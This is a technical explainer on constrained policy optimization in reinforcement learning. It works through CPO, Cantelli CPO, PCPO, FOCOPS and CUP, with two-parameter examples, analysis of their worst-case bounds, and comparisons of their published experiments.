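In all three cases, the algorithm then uses a backtracking line search, as TRPO does, to test the step on the recorded data and shorten it if necessary. CPO's version also checks the predicted cost. The CPO code in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* multiplies the step by 0.8 up to ten times, which can reduce it to about a tenth of its length. The search catches errors from the straight-line approximations, but it can't detect costs in states missing from the data. It also helps less when the policy starts over budget, because a shorter step usually removes less of the excess.

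### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with $H$ equal to the identity matrix, $g=(1,0)$, $a=(1,1)$ and $\delta=0.5$. The trust region is then a circle of radius 1. Only the first parameter affects reward, while raising either one adds cost. These values give $u=1$, $v=1$ and $w=2$.

| Excess $c$ | Step | Cost weight $\lambda$ | Predicted change in reward | Predicted excess afterward |
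|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | (0.91, −0.41) | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | (−0.37, −0.93) | 1.67 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.71, −0.71) | none | −0.71 | 0.59 |

At $c=-2$, no step in the circle can add more than 1.41 to the cost, so the budget doesn't restrict the step and the policy moves straight along the reward gradient. At $c=0$, the step can't increase the cost. It raises the first parameter to gain reward and lowers the second by the same amount to cancel the added cost. This step points along $g-0.5a$, so a Lagrangian method with a penalty weight of 0.5 would move in the same direction.

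The row for $c=-0.5$ shows that the budget can change the step before the policy reaches the boundary. The ordinary step would add 1 to the cost, but the budget allows an increase of only 0.5. Achiam's group contrasts this with a 2007 method by Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya, which corrects the gradient only for constraints that are already active, so it can't prevent a policy from becoming unsafe.

As the excess approaches 1.41, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the step turns toward the recovery step, $(-0.71,-0.71)$, so the update does not jump when the formula changes. At $c=2$, one recovery step leaves a predicted excess of 0.59. If the gradients stay about the same, an ordinary CPO step can then return the policy to the budget.

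### Why the guarantee is only for near satisfaction

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far the new policy can exceed the budget, provided the update solves the surrogate problem:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\;\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]\Big|.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2\delta}$ comes from the size of the trust region. A limit on KL divergence also limits how much the action probabilities can change, but this second limit shrinks only with the square root of the first, so halving the bound requires a trust region a quarter of the size.

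The discount factor $\gamma$ enters twice. A small change in actions at each step can add up to a large change in the states the agent visits, which contributes a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The resulting error in the predicted cost accumulates over the discounted future, which contributes a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The last factor, $\epsilon_C$, is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. This average would be zero in every state if the policy had not changed. The trust region limits the policy's average change over states, so the policy can still change a lot in a state the agent rarely visits.

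With the experimental settings of $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound multiplies $\epsilon_C$ by about 5,600. If $\epsilon_C$ were 0.1, the bound would allow the cost to exceed the budget by 560, nearly three times what a humanoid would accumulate by spending the whole episode outside the strip. At a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier would be about 13.

The trust region doesn't even tighten the worst-case bound at these settings. One step in the proof bounds the shift in visited states, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes in visit probabilities. That sum can't exceed 2, but the proof bounds it at about 28. Using 2 instead gives a multiplier of 400, which holds without a trust region. The KL limit would improve on that only if $\delta$ were below about 0.00005, 200 times smaller than the value in the experiments.

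The proof also assumes exact cost advantages, but the algorithm estimates them from a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps. With the ant and humanoid robots, errors in these estimates sometimes made the cost gradient much too large, so the algorithm took unsafe steps. In the example above with $c=1$, if the algorithm estimates $a$ as $(2,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$, it takes the step $(0.41,-0.91)$. It predicts that this step will remove the excess, but an excess of 0.5 remains. Achiam's group fixed the problem by changing a setting of the advantage estimator so that it gave less weight to costs long after an action.

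The guarantee in the paper's abstract is accordingly for "near-constraint satisfaction", although other passages omit "near". Actual violations can be far smaller than the bound, since the worst case requires every error to be as large as possible at the same time, but experiments are needed to determine whether they are small in practice.

### The experiments of 2017

The original tests used Circle and a second task called Gather, in which a robot receives a reward of 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" trained on both tasks, and a humanoid trained only on Circle.

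| Task | Steps per episode | Budget | Runs (seeds) | Look-ahead for the padded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 5 | 5 steps |
| Ant Circle | 500 | 10 | 10 | 20 steps |
| Humanoid Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 steps |
| Point Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 5 | not used |
| Ant Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 steps |

The paper pads the cost in every task but Point Gather, and calls this cost shaping. The padding uses a small neural network, trained alongside the policy, to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the time shown in the last column. This provides a margin for error and gives the agent a signal before it has done anything unsafe. In a separate comparison on the original cost, CPO nearly met the budget without padding, and padding corrected almost all of the remaining error. The main results, however, measure the padded cost wherever the algorithm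 used it.

The closely matched Lagrangian method, which the paper calls primal-dual optimization, used the traditional running-total rule for $\lambda$. On average across runs, CPO brought the cost close to the budget in every task and kept it there. In the two point-mass tasks, it followed the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian method usually met the budget by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. CPO generally kept costs closer to the budget, without earning less reward.

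In Ant Circle, the Lagrangian agent roughly met the budget for about 350 iterations because it had not yet learned to run. Once it did, its cost rose faster than the weight could adjust. In the point-mass tasks, a high starting weight of 1,000 kept the cost within the budget but could reduce the return substantially.

The paper also compared CPO with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 on the padded cost. In Ant Circle, agents with a penalty of 1 pursued reward and incurred enormous costs, while agents with a penalty of 5 kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. A nearly straight frontier between return and cost would produce such an abrupt change. Or the higher penalty may have discouraged the ant from moving before it had learned to run. No run used a penalty between 1 and 5, so a fixed value such as 2 or 3 might have worked, but finding it would have required a search that CPO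 did not need.

These results are good evidence that CPO controls cost better during training than a running-total rule with a constant step size. Achiam's group tried two step sizes for that rule and reported the better one. PID rules for the penalty weight came three years later. Achiam wrote in his thesis that the Safety Gym benchmark had exposed CPO's limits and led him toward PID rules.

### Limiting the chance of a costly episode

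*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* keeps CPO's update but addresses the costly episodes that a budget on expected cost still allows. It constrains the probability that the cost of an episode exceeds a limit $\ell$. This probability must be at most $\varepsilon$, for example 2%. (The method appeared in January 2026, and a September revision renames it Canary.)

Very costly episodes are rare, which makes their probability hard to estimate. If a policy exceeds the limit in 2% of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two that carry any information. The method therefore uses an upper bound, Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the episode cost. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance. When the mean is below the limit,

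$$P(\text{cost}>\ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

Keeping the right-hand side at or below $\varepsilon$ requires

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon-1\right)\sigma^2 \le (\ell-\mu)^2.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$, the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean cost can be at most 80. If costs followed a bell curve, about two standard deviations would be enough, and the mean could be nearly 130.

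To use this limit in a CPO update, the algorithm also has to express the squared cost of an episode as a sum over steps. If the agent has already accumulated a cost of $y$, a new cost of $c_t$ increases the square by $c_t^2+2yc_t$. For example, three collisions with a cost of 1 each add 1, 3 and 5, which sum to $3^2$. Because each increase depends on the running cost $y$, the method includes $y$ in the state that the agent observes.

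Each update now has two cost limits, one on the mean and one from Cantelli's inequality, and the algorithm determines which of them affect the step. Recovery depends on which limit cannot be met. If no step in the trust region brings the predicted mean cost below $\ell$, the algorithm only lowers the mean. If the mean can meet its limit but the Cantelli limit cannot be met, the algorithm gets as close to the Cantelli limit as possible while keeping the predicted mean within $\ell$.

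The experiments covered three tasks with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and 30 seeds per method. In EcoAnt, an ant runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, an agent navigates among hazards, and in IcyLake, it crosses a small grid with icy tiles. One comparison method was CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit and a budget of 0.02. Another, CVaR-CPO, limits the average cost over the worst 2% of episodes. The table covers the second half of training, and "runs within 2%" is the share of seeds whose average probability of exceeding the limit was at most 2%.

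| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Runs within 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Cantelli CPO | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Cantelli CPO | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Cantelli CPO | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
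| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Cantelli CPO had the lowest chance of exceeding the limit in every task, and also the lowest return of these three methods. In EcoAnt, its return was 40% of CPO's, and its risk of exceeding the limit was a fifteenth of that of CPO's final policies. The CPO results are weak evidence of how CPO handles an ordinary budget, because a signal from one episode in 50 is much sparser than the costs in the 2017 tests.

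The new method inherits CPO's worst-case bound, including the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the cost discount. Like CPO's, the bound omits estimation errors. The experiments didn't discount costs ($\gamma=1$), which makes the bound infinite, so it guarantees nothing about these runs.

In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run also ended up violating the Cantelli limit the updates were meant to enforce. In the median run, the mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below $\ell$ in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, short of the required seven. Most of these policies still kept the actual probability of exceeding $\ell$ under 2%, because the inequality is so conservative. A normal distribution would have greatly underestimated this probability, however, putting it at around one in a billion in EcoAnt, about two million times lower than the actual rate.

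## Projection methods: improve the reward first, then return to the budget

CPO searches for a single step that stays within both the budget and the trust region. Projection methods use two steps, first improving the reward while ignoring the budget, then moving to the nearest policy that meets it.

"Projection" has three meanings in this field. They are easy to confuse because all of them involve replacing something with its nearest allowed substitute.

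Projecting a policy onto the constraint set during training changes the policy's parameters so that its expected cost falls within the budget. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) is named after this operation.

Projecting an action happens every time the agent acts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, describe a method called Safety Layer, which takes the action $\pi(s)$ that the policy network proposes and finds the closest action $z$ that a learned cost model considers safe:

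$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; \tfrac12\|z-\pi(s)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s)^Tz + e(s)\le m.$$

Here $m$ is the limit, and $h(s)$ and $e(s)$ come from the cost model. Suppose the network proposes a motor command of 0.8, and the model predicts a cost of 0.5 plus the size of the command. If the limit is 1, the agent carries out the nearest safe command, 0.5, instead. This correction doesn't change the network, so it would propose 0.8 again in the same state. The corrected command may not be the best safe one, because a safe command further from 0.8 could earn more reward.

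Fitting a network to an ideal policy is also a kind of projection. Some algorithms first calculate ideal action probabilities, which the network may be unable to reproduce exactly, and then train the network to match them as closely as possible. The allowed set in this projection contains every policy the network can represent, whether or not it meets the budget.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (Uchibe and Doya, 2007), an early relative of PCPO, projects the gradient instead of the policy. For example, with $a=(1,1)$, textbook gradient projection turns a reward gradient of $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,-0.5)$, a direction that still increases reward but keeps the cost constant.

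### The two steps of PCPO

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, begin each update with an ordinary TRPO step along $H^{-1}g$, which uses only the reward. The projection then looks for the step closest to this reward step, $\Delta_{1/2}$, that meets the straight-line approximation of the budget:

$$\min_\Delta\; \tfrac12(\Delta-\Delta_{1/2})^TL\,(\Delta-\Delta_{1/2}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c+a^T\Delta\le0.$$

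The matrix $L$ defines what "closest" means. If $L=H$, the projection minimizes the approximate KL divergence, so it changes the policy's behavior as little as possible. If $L$ is the identity matrix, the projection minimizes the Euclidean distance between the parameters.

If the reward step already meets the budget, the projection changes nothing. Otherwise the nearest allowed step lies on the boundary. At that point, any further reduction in distance would have to increase the cost, which means that $L(\Delta-\Delta_{1/2})$ points directly against $a$. The correction therefore runs along $-L^{-1}a$, and its length is whatever brings the predicted excess to zero:

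$$\Delta = \Delta_{1/2} - \max\left(0,\;\frac{c+a^T\Delta_{1/2}}{a^TL^{-1}a}\right)L^{-1}a.$$

Like CPO, PCPO computes products with $H^{-1}$ using the conjugate gradient method. It does not use CPO's line search, and it updates feasible and infeasible policies with the same formula. When there are several budgets, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting onto each constraint set in turn.

The two-parameter example from the discussion of CPO shows how the methods differ. It has $g=(1,0)$, $a=(1,1)$ and $\delta=0.5$, and $H$ is the identity matrix, so both distances give the same projection. The reward step is always $(1,0)$, which adds 1 to the cost.

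| Excess $c$ | PCPO's step | Change in reward, PCPO | Change in reward, CPO | KL divergence of PCPO's step (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | (−0.15, −1.15) | −0.15 | −0.37 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (−0.5, −1.5) | −0.5 | −0.71 | 1.25 |

At $c=0$, PCPO moves in the same direction as CPO but not as far, because the projection shortens the step and PCPO doesn't extend it back to the boundary of the trust region.

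At $c=2$, the reward step raises the predicted excess to 3, and the projection subtracts $1.5\,a$ to remove all of it. The result, $(-0.5,-1.5)$, reaches the linearized boundary in one update, whereas CPO's recovery step leaves an excess of 0.59. PCPO also gives up less reward. But its step has length 1.58, which exceeds the trust-region radius of 1. CPO couldn't take this step because its trust region limits the whole update, while PCPO's limits only the reward step.

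### A weaker bound for policies over budget

The larger step matters because the gradients are reliable only near the current policy. Yang and colleagues show that a KL projection from a feasible policy keeps the whole update within the trust region, up to approximation error, so CPO's worst-case bound carries over. For a policy over budget, they bound the divergence of the update by

$$\delta+\frac{c^2}{2\,a^TH^{-1}a}.$$

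The second term is the divergence needed to remove the existing excess. At $c=2$ it equals 1, for a total of 1.5, and the actual step uses 1.25. Replacing $\delta$ in CPO's bound with this larger quantity gives

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\left(\delta+\frac{c^2}{2\,a^TH^{-1}a}\right)}.$$

In the example, the permitted violation is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times as large as for an update from a feasible policy. For large excesses, it grows roughly in proportion to $c$. PCPO can therefore compute an update meant to return fully to the budget from any distance, but the guarantee that the update will succeed weakens as that distance grows.

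The paper's experiments used $\delta=0.0001$ and mostly $\gamma=0.995$, which multiply $\epsilon_C$ by about 560 for a feasible policy. This multiplier is a tenth of the one for CPO's settings, but still larger than the 400 that holds without any trust region.

Yang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the change in reward. The bound is negative, so it limits the loss from an update but does not guarantee a gain. The proof has a gap for policies over budget. It drops the first-order change in reward, which is valid only if that change is zero or positive, and in the example it is −0.5 at $c=2$.

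### The two distances stop at different policies

PCPO comes to rest on the boundary only if the projection exactly undoes the reward step. The reward step runs along $H^{-1}g$ and the correction along $-L^{-1}a$, so these two directions have to be opposite. With the KL projection, $H^{-1}$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

$$g=\lambda a,\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

This is the KKT condition for a policy on the boundary. With the Euclidean projection, only the reward step contains $H^{-1}$, and the condition becomes

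$$H^{-1}g=\lambda a,\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

Theorem 4.1 of the PCPO paper states both conditions. The difference can change the answer as well as the route to it, as a small example shows. The example is not from the paper but follows directly from the update formula.

Take a policy exactly on the budget, with

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=(1,1),\qquad g=(4,1).$$

The first parameter affects reward more than the second, but changing it also changes behavior more. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives $H^{-1}g=(1,1)$, so the reward step raises both parameters equally. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary, so the nearest boundary point is where the update began. The Euclidean projection returns to that point, making the total update zero.

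The Euclidean version has stopped at a suboptimal policy, because raising the first parameter and lowering the second by the same amount would increase the reward by 3 per unit without changing the cost. The KL projection moves in this direction, and its update for $\delta=0.5$ is $(0.27,-0.27)$.

No cost weight would make a weighted sum of reward and cost stationary here either, because $(4,1)=\lambda(1,1)$ would require $\lambda$ to be 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. A Lagrangian method would therefore keep moving whatever its weight. If the reward has diminishing returns in each parameter, a run doesn't have to hit this point by luck, because sufficiently small Euclidean updates push nearby boundary policies toward it from both sides.

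Conversely, the Euclidean version can move away from a point that passes the KKT test. If $g=(1,1)$, the policy passes with $\lambda=1$ and the KL version stops, but the Euclidean version takes the step $(-0.34,0.34)$, which moves along the boundary and gains nothing to first order. This contradicts another part of Theorem 4.1, that small Euclidean updates improve the reward when no singular value of $H$ exceeds 1. Dividing $H$ by 4 meets that condition and only doubles the length of the step. The proof treats multiplication by $H^{-1}$ as if it stretched every direction equally.

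The KL version's stopping condition is only a local test, however. Yang and colleagues illustrate the two projections by maximizing $5x_1^2-x_2^2$ subject to $x_1+x_2\le-1$. They list three boundary points where the KL update is zero, but only $(0.25,-1.25)$ satisfies the condition in their theorem. That point has the lowest objective value on the boundary. In their example, the KL version converged to a local optimum from one starting point, while the Euclidean version kept improving without limit from the same point. They caution that the Euclidean projection will not always find the better solution.

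### PCPO's own experiments

Yang and colleagues used four tasks. Circle and Gather came from the CPO paper, but without the padded cost, and each had two possible agents, a point mass or an ant. The other two tasks simulate traffic. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and should not keep any light red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it controls autonomous vehicles where lanes merge, and human drivers should not be stuck at low speed for more than 10 seconds. This makes six combinations of task and agent, with five runs per algorithm.

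Overall, the paper reports 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. The largest differences were in the two point-mass tasks. At the same level of reward, PCPO had accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO in Point Circle and 15 times less in Point Gather, compared with 5.4 times less in Bottleneck. A ratio can be very large when one of the totals is close to zero, so the factor of 66 is a poor measure of how much harm CPO caused in absolute terms.

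The small step size probably helped PCPO too. Every algorithm used $\delta=0.0001$, a hundredth of the value in CPO's Circle experiments. At this setting, CPO switches to its recovery step when the policy is over budget by a tenth as much, and each recovery step is a tenth as long. The trust region doesn't limit PCPO's projection, so some of PCPO's advantage may come from taking larger steps when over budget rather than from the projection itself.

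The paper compares PCPO with a running-total Lagrangian method and a fixed cost weight only on the two point-mass tasks. In Point Circle, the Lagrangian agent's cost fluctuated because its weight adjusted too slowly. The paper omits both baselines from the two ant tasks and the two traffic tasks, citing clarity. The experiments are evidence that PCPO can recover faster than CPO at a small $\delta$, but they cannot show that it outperforms a Lagrangian method on the harder tasks.

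In practice, projecting with KL divergence improved reward more steadily, while projecting with Euclidean distance violated the budget less in most of the larger tasks. The Euclidean version had the higher reward around iteration 2,250 in Ant Circle but the lower reward in Point Gather. In a test with a budget of zero and a smaller safe area, it settled on a poor policy in Point Gather. That fits the theory of its stopping points, although an ordinary local optimum would look the same.

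In Grid, the KL version exceeded the budget more than plain TRPO, which ignores cost. Yang and colleagues traced this to the matrix $H$. Some parameter directions affected behavior far more than others, so ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method gave a poor estimate of $H^{-1}a$, and the projection moved in the wrong direction. Twenty iterations gave a better estimate and fewer violations. The Euclidean correction runs along $a$ itself, so it avoids this source of error.

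### FOCOPS: an ideal policy with a cost weight inside it

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, take CPO's surrogate problem but solve it for the action probabilities instead of the network's parameters. Their algorithm is known as FOCOPS. The predicted reward and cost are linear in these probabilities, and the KL limit is convex, so the problem has an exact solution without any straight-line approximation. If the current policy $\pi_k$ is feasible, the best update is

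$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{\kappa}\right).$$

The factor $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\kappa$ is again the multiplier for the trust region. Although the problem sets a hard budget, its solution contains the summed advantage from Lagrangian methods.

For example, with $\lambda=0.6$, the shortcut and the better steering angle from the PPO-Lagrangian example both have a summed advantage of 0.2. With $\kappa=1.5$, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{0.2/1.5}$, or about 1.14, before rescaling the probabilities.

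In the exact solution, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ depend on the budget and the current cost and are recalculated for every update. This calculation needs $Z(s)$, a sum or integral over all actions in each state, which makes it impractical for a robot with many joints. FOCOPS instead keeps $\kappa$ fixed, at 1.5 in the best setting, and adjusts the cost weight with PPO-Lagrangian's running-total rule, adding an upper limit. In the tests, removing this limit lowered performance by only 0.3% on average.

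The rule for adjusting $\lambda$ is an approximation. The exact slope has two parts, the current room under the budget and the predicted change in cost under the ideal policy. Zhang and colleagues set the predicted change to zero because the ideal policy is close to the current one. CPO uses this prediction to keep its next step within the budget. FOCOPS omits it, so its $\lambda$ responds only to costs that have already occurred.

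After deriving the ideal policy's form, FOCOPS trains the network to match it by minimizing the average KL divergence $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The gradient has one term that raises the summed advantage and another that pulls the network back toward $\pi_k$. The pull is zero at the start of an update, so the first gradient step points in the same direction as a Lagrangian step with the same weight. Later steps skip states where the policy has changed too much, and the update ends when the average KL divergence exceeds $\delta$. Belouadah and colleagues accordingly describe FOCOPS as a first-order primal-dual method. CPO's worst-case bound applies to the ideal policy, which the fitted network may not match exactly.

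Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with CPO and two Lagrangian methods in six tasks with a speed limit and two versions of Circle, using ten seeds. FOCOPS had the highest return in seven of the eight tasks. In HalfCheetah, the TRPO version of the Lagrangian method had a slightly higher return but exceeded the budget by almost 9%. FOCOPS's average cost exceeded the budget in two tasks, by at most about 3%.

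### CUP: a cost weight inside the projection

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) introduced constrained update projection (CUP) in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. CUP keeps PCPO's two steps but uses ordinary gradient descent for both. It needs neither straight-line approximations nor the inverse of $H$. The first step maximizes the estimated reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The result is an intermediate policy, $\pi_{k+1/2}$, which may exceed the budget.

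The second step looks for the policy closest to $\pi_{k+1/2}$ whose predicted cost is within the budget. The prediction includes a safety margin proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from $\pi_k$, like the margin in the stricter form of CPO. With a neural network, this projection has no simple formula, so CUP turns it into a Lagrangian problem:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\nu\ge0}\;D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\,\|\,\pi)+\nu\,\big(\hat C(\pi)-d\big).$$

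Here $\hat C(\pi)$ is the predicted cost with its margin. The weight $\nu$ trades this cost against distance from the intermediate policy. The reward is not part of the trade-off because the first step already accounts for it. CUP adjusts $\nu$ after each batch by the same running-total rule, whereas PCPO recalculates the size of its correction from the current excess. If $\nu$ is still too small after a sudden rise in cost, CUP's projected policy can remain over budget.

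The paper proves a worst-case bound that accounts for generalized advantage estimation, the usual way of blending short-term and long-term estimates of an action's effect. For most settings of this estimator, the bound grows with the number of possible states. Robots with continuous positions and speeds have infinitely many states, so the bound guarantees nothing for the paper's robot tasks.

The table gives return, then cost, from the two papers' tests with ten seeds. The budgets are rounded and almost identical in both.

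| Task | Budget | FOCOPS, own paper | FOCOPS, CUP paper | PCPO, CUP paper | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,830 / 102.8 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 91 / 174.8 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper | 83 | 1,953 / 81.8 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 215 / 36.6 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 31.9 / 25.3 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 37.7 / 74.4 | 33.4 / 23.3 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 4,530 / 18.6 | 543 / 20.0 | 962 / 48.7 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
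| Humanoid Circle | 50 | 1,106 / 49.9 | 713 / 47.7 | 525 / 50.8 | 769 / 48.2 |

CUP met the budget on average in all five tasks and had the highest return among the methods that did. PCPO exceeded the budget in four tasks, three of them by a wide margin, which is very different from the results in its own paper. The CUP paper attributes such failures to the straight-line and curvature approximations but does not test this explanation separately.

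Returns from the two papers are hard to compare. In Humanoid, FOCOPS's return was 4,530 in its own paper, about eight times its return in CUP's tests and more than four times CUP's best result for the same robot and nearly the same budget. CPO's return was also far lower in CUP's tests, at 327 compared with 3,953. Because both methods dropped so sharply, a difference in experimental setup is a more likely cause than a weakness of either algorithm.

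## When a boundary update is a weighted sum

CPO and PCPO treat the budget as a limit and don't require anyone to choose a cost weight, which Yang and colleagues list as one of PCPO's advantages. Both methods still produce a cost weight during each update, and in most cases their step is the one a Lagrangian method would take with that same weight.

### How CPO arrives at a weight

When the budget affects the step, CPO moves the policy by

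$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda a).$$

The vector $g-\lambda a$ is the gradient that a Lagrangian method follows. Multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ gives the natural gradient, the direction that improves the Lagrangian objective most for a given small change in behavior. When the budget is active, CPO steps in this direction to the edge of the trust region, as TRPO would for the same objective. CPO's step is therefore exactly the TRPO step for the summed advantage, $A_R-\lambda A_C$.

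The two-parameter example from the discussion of CPO confirms this. There, $g=(1,0)$, $a=(1,1)$, $\delta=0.5$ and $H$ is the identity matrix. At an excess of −0.5 the weight is 0.31, so $g-\lambda a=(0.69,-0.31)$. Scaling this vector to the trust region's radius of 1 gives $(0.91,-0.41)$, the step CPO takes.

Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that their updates resemble those of primal-dual (Lagrangian) methods, but write that the crucial difference is how CPO computes its multipliers. A primal-dual method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, while CPO computes new ones "from scratch at each update". They also describe CPO as picking penalty coefficients automatically. Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, go further and list both CPO and PCPO among the primal-dual methods.

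The equality doesn't depend on the linear approximations, since the exact solution that FOCOPS starts from also contains the summed advantage. With several budgets, CPO's formula subtracts one weighted cost gradient per budget.

To some extent this result is unavoidable. Once an algorithm has reduced a batch of data to $g$, $a$, $H$ and the excess, the natural updates are combinations of $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}a$, and any combination that favors reward and opposes cost is a weighted sum. The methods differ in how they choose the weight.

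### The weight inside PCPO

With the KL projection, PCPO's update has the same form. Let $\kappa_0=\sqrt{u/2\delta}$, which is the value of $\kappa$ for a step that ignores the budget. (As before, $u=g^TH^{-1}g$, $v=g^TH^{-1}a$ and $w=a^TH^{-1}a$.) The reward step is $H^{-1}g/\kappa_0$, and subtracting the correction leaves

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\kappa_0}\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda a),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{v+\kappa_0c}{w}\right).$$

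CPO's weight is $(v+\kappa c)/w$, which differs from PCPO's only in $\kappa$. CPO sets $\kappa$ so that the whole step fits in the trust region. PCPO sets $\kappa$ during the reward step, before accounting for the budget, so its corrected step can be shorter or longer than the trust region's radius.

This derivation needs the same $H$ in both steps. Strictly, the projection starts from the intermediate policy, whose Fisher matrix is slightly different. Yang and colleagues reuse the matrix from the reward step to save computation, which makes the equality exact.

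In the two-parameter example, the weights are:

| Excess $c$ | CPO's weight | PCPO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 2 | infinite | 1.5 |

At the boundary the excess is zero, so $\kappa$ drops out of the formula and both weights equal $v/w$. They are equal again at an excess of 1, which is the cost the reward step would add. Above 1, CPO's weight grows much faster because CPO has to remove the excess without leaving the trust region.

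When the cost exceeds its limit by 2, CPO takes its recovery step, which corresponds to an infinite weight on cost. If the weights on reward and cost are scaled to sum to 1, as in PPO-Lagrangian, the weight on reward is 0 in CPO and 0.4 in PCPO.

### What happens when the weight is wrong

A Lagrangian method uses whatever weight it has accumulated so far. Suppose it reaches the boundary in the same example, with the same trust region:

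| Weight | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.92, −0.39) | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

Only a weight of 0.5 reproduces the CPO step. With a weight of 0.3, the policy gains the most reward but exceeds the cost budget by 0.53. With a step size of 0.01, that excess raises the weight only to about 0.305. With a weight of 1, the policy gives up all the available reward to lower a cost that already met the budget.

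The predicted change in cost has the same sign as $v-\lambda w$, regardless of step length. Predicted cost therefore rises if the weight $\lambda$ is below $v/w$ and falls if it is above. CPO and PCPO can calculate this threshold from each batch, whereas a running-total rule has to find it by adjusting the weight when cost is above or below the limit. The threshold also changes as the policy learns, as it did when the ant in the 2017 experiments learned to run.

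A freshly computed weight, however, depends on estimates of $g$, $a$, $H$ and $c$ from a single batch, so an error in the cost gradient changes the weight immediately. A running total depends only on measured costs and averages out some of their noise.

### One weight for every state

CPO can make costly actions more likely in some states if it lowers expected cost enough in others, although the words "boundary" and "limit" suggest that it stops the agent from doing certain things. This is possible because the budget applies to expected cost over whole episodes, so each batch has one $\lambda$ for all the states in it.

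Suppose the first parameter in the example sets a robot's speed in a corridor that leads to its goal, and the second sets its speed in a storeroom. Driving faster adds the same cost in both places but earns reward only in the corridor. At the boundary, CPO raises the first parameter by 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71. The expected cost stays on budget, but people in the corridor face more risk. A Lagrangian method with a weight of 0.5 would make the same trade.

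The same holds for single actions. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, an action with a reward advantage of 10 and a cost advantage of 12 has a summed advantage of 2.8, so the update raises its probability even though it is very costly. Giving each state its own budget would require a separate weight $\lambda(s)$ for each one. Methods that correct each action before the agent carries it out, such as Safety Layer, work state by state, but CPO, KL-projected PCPO and the usual Lagrangian methods do not.

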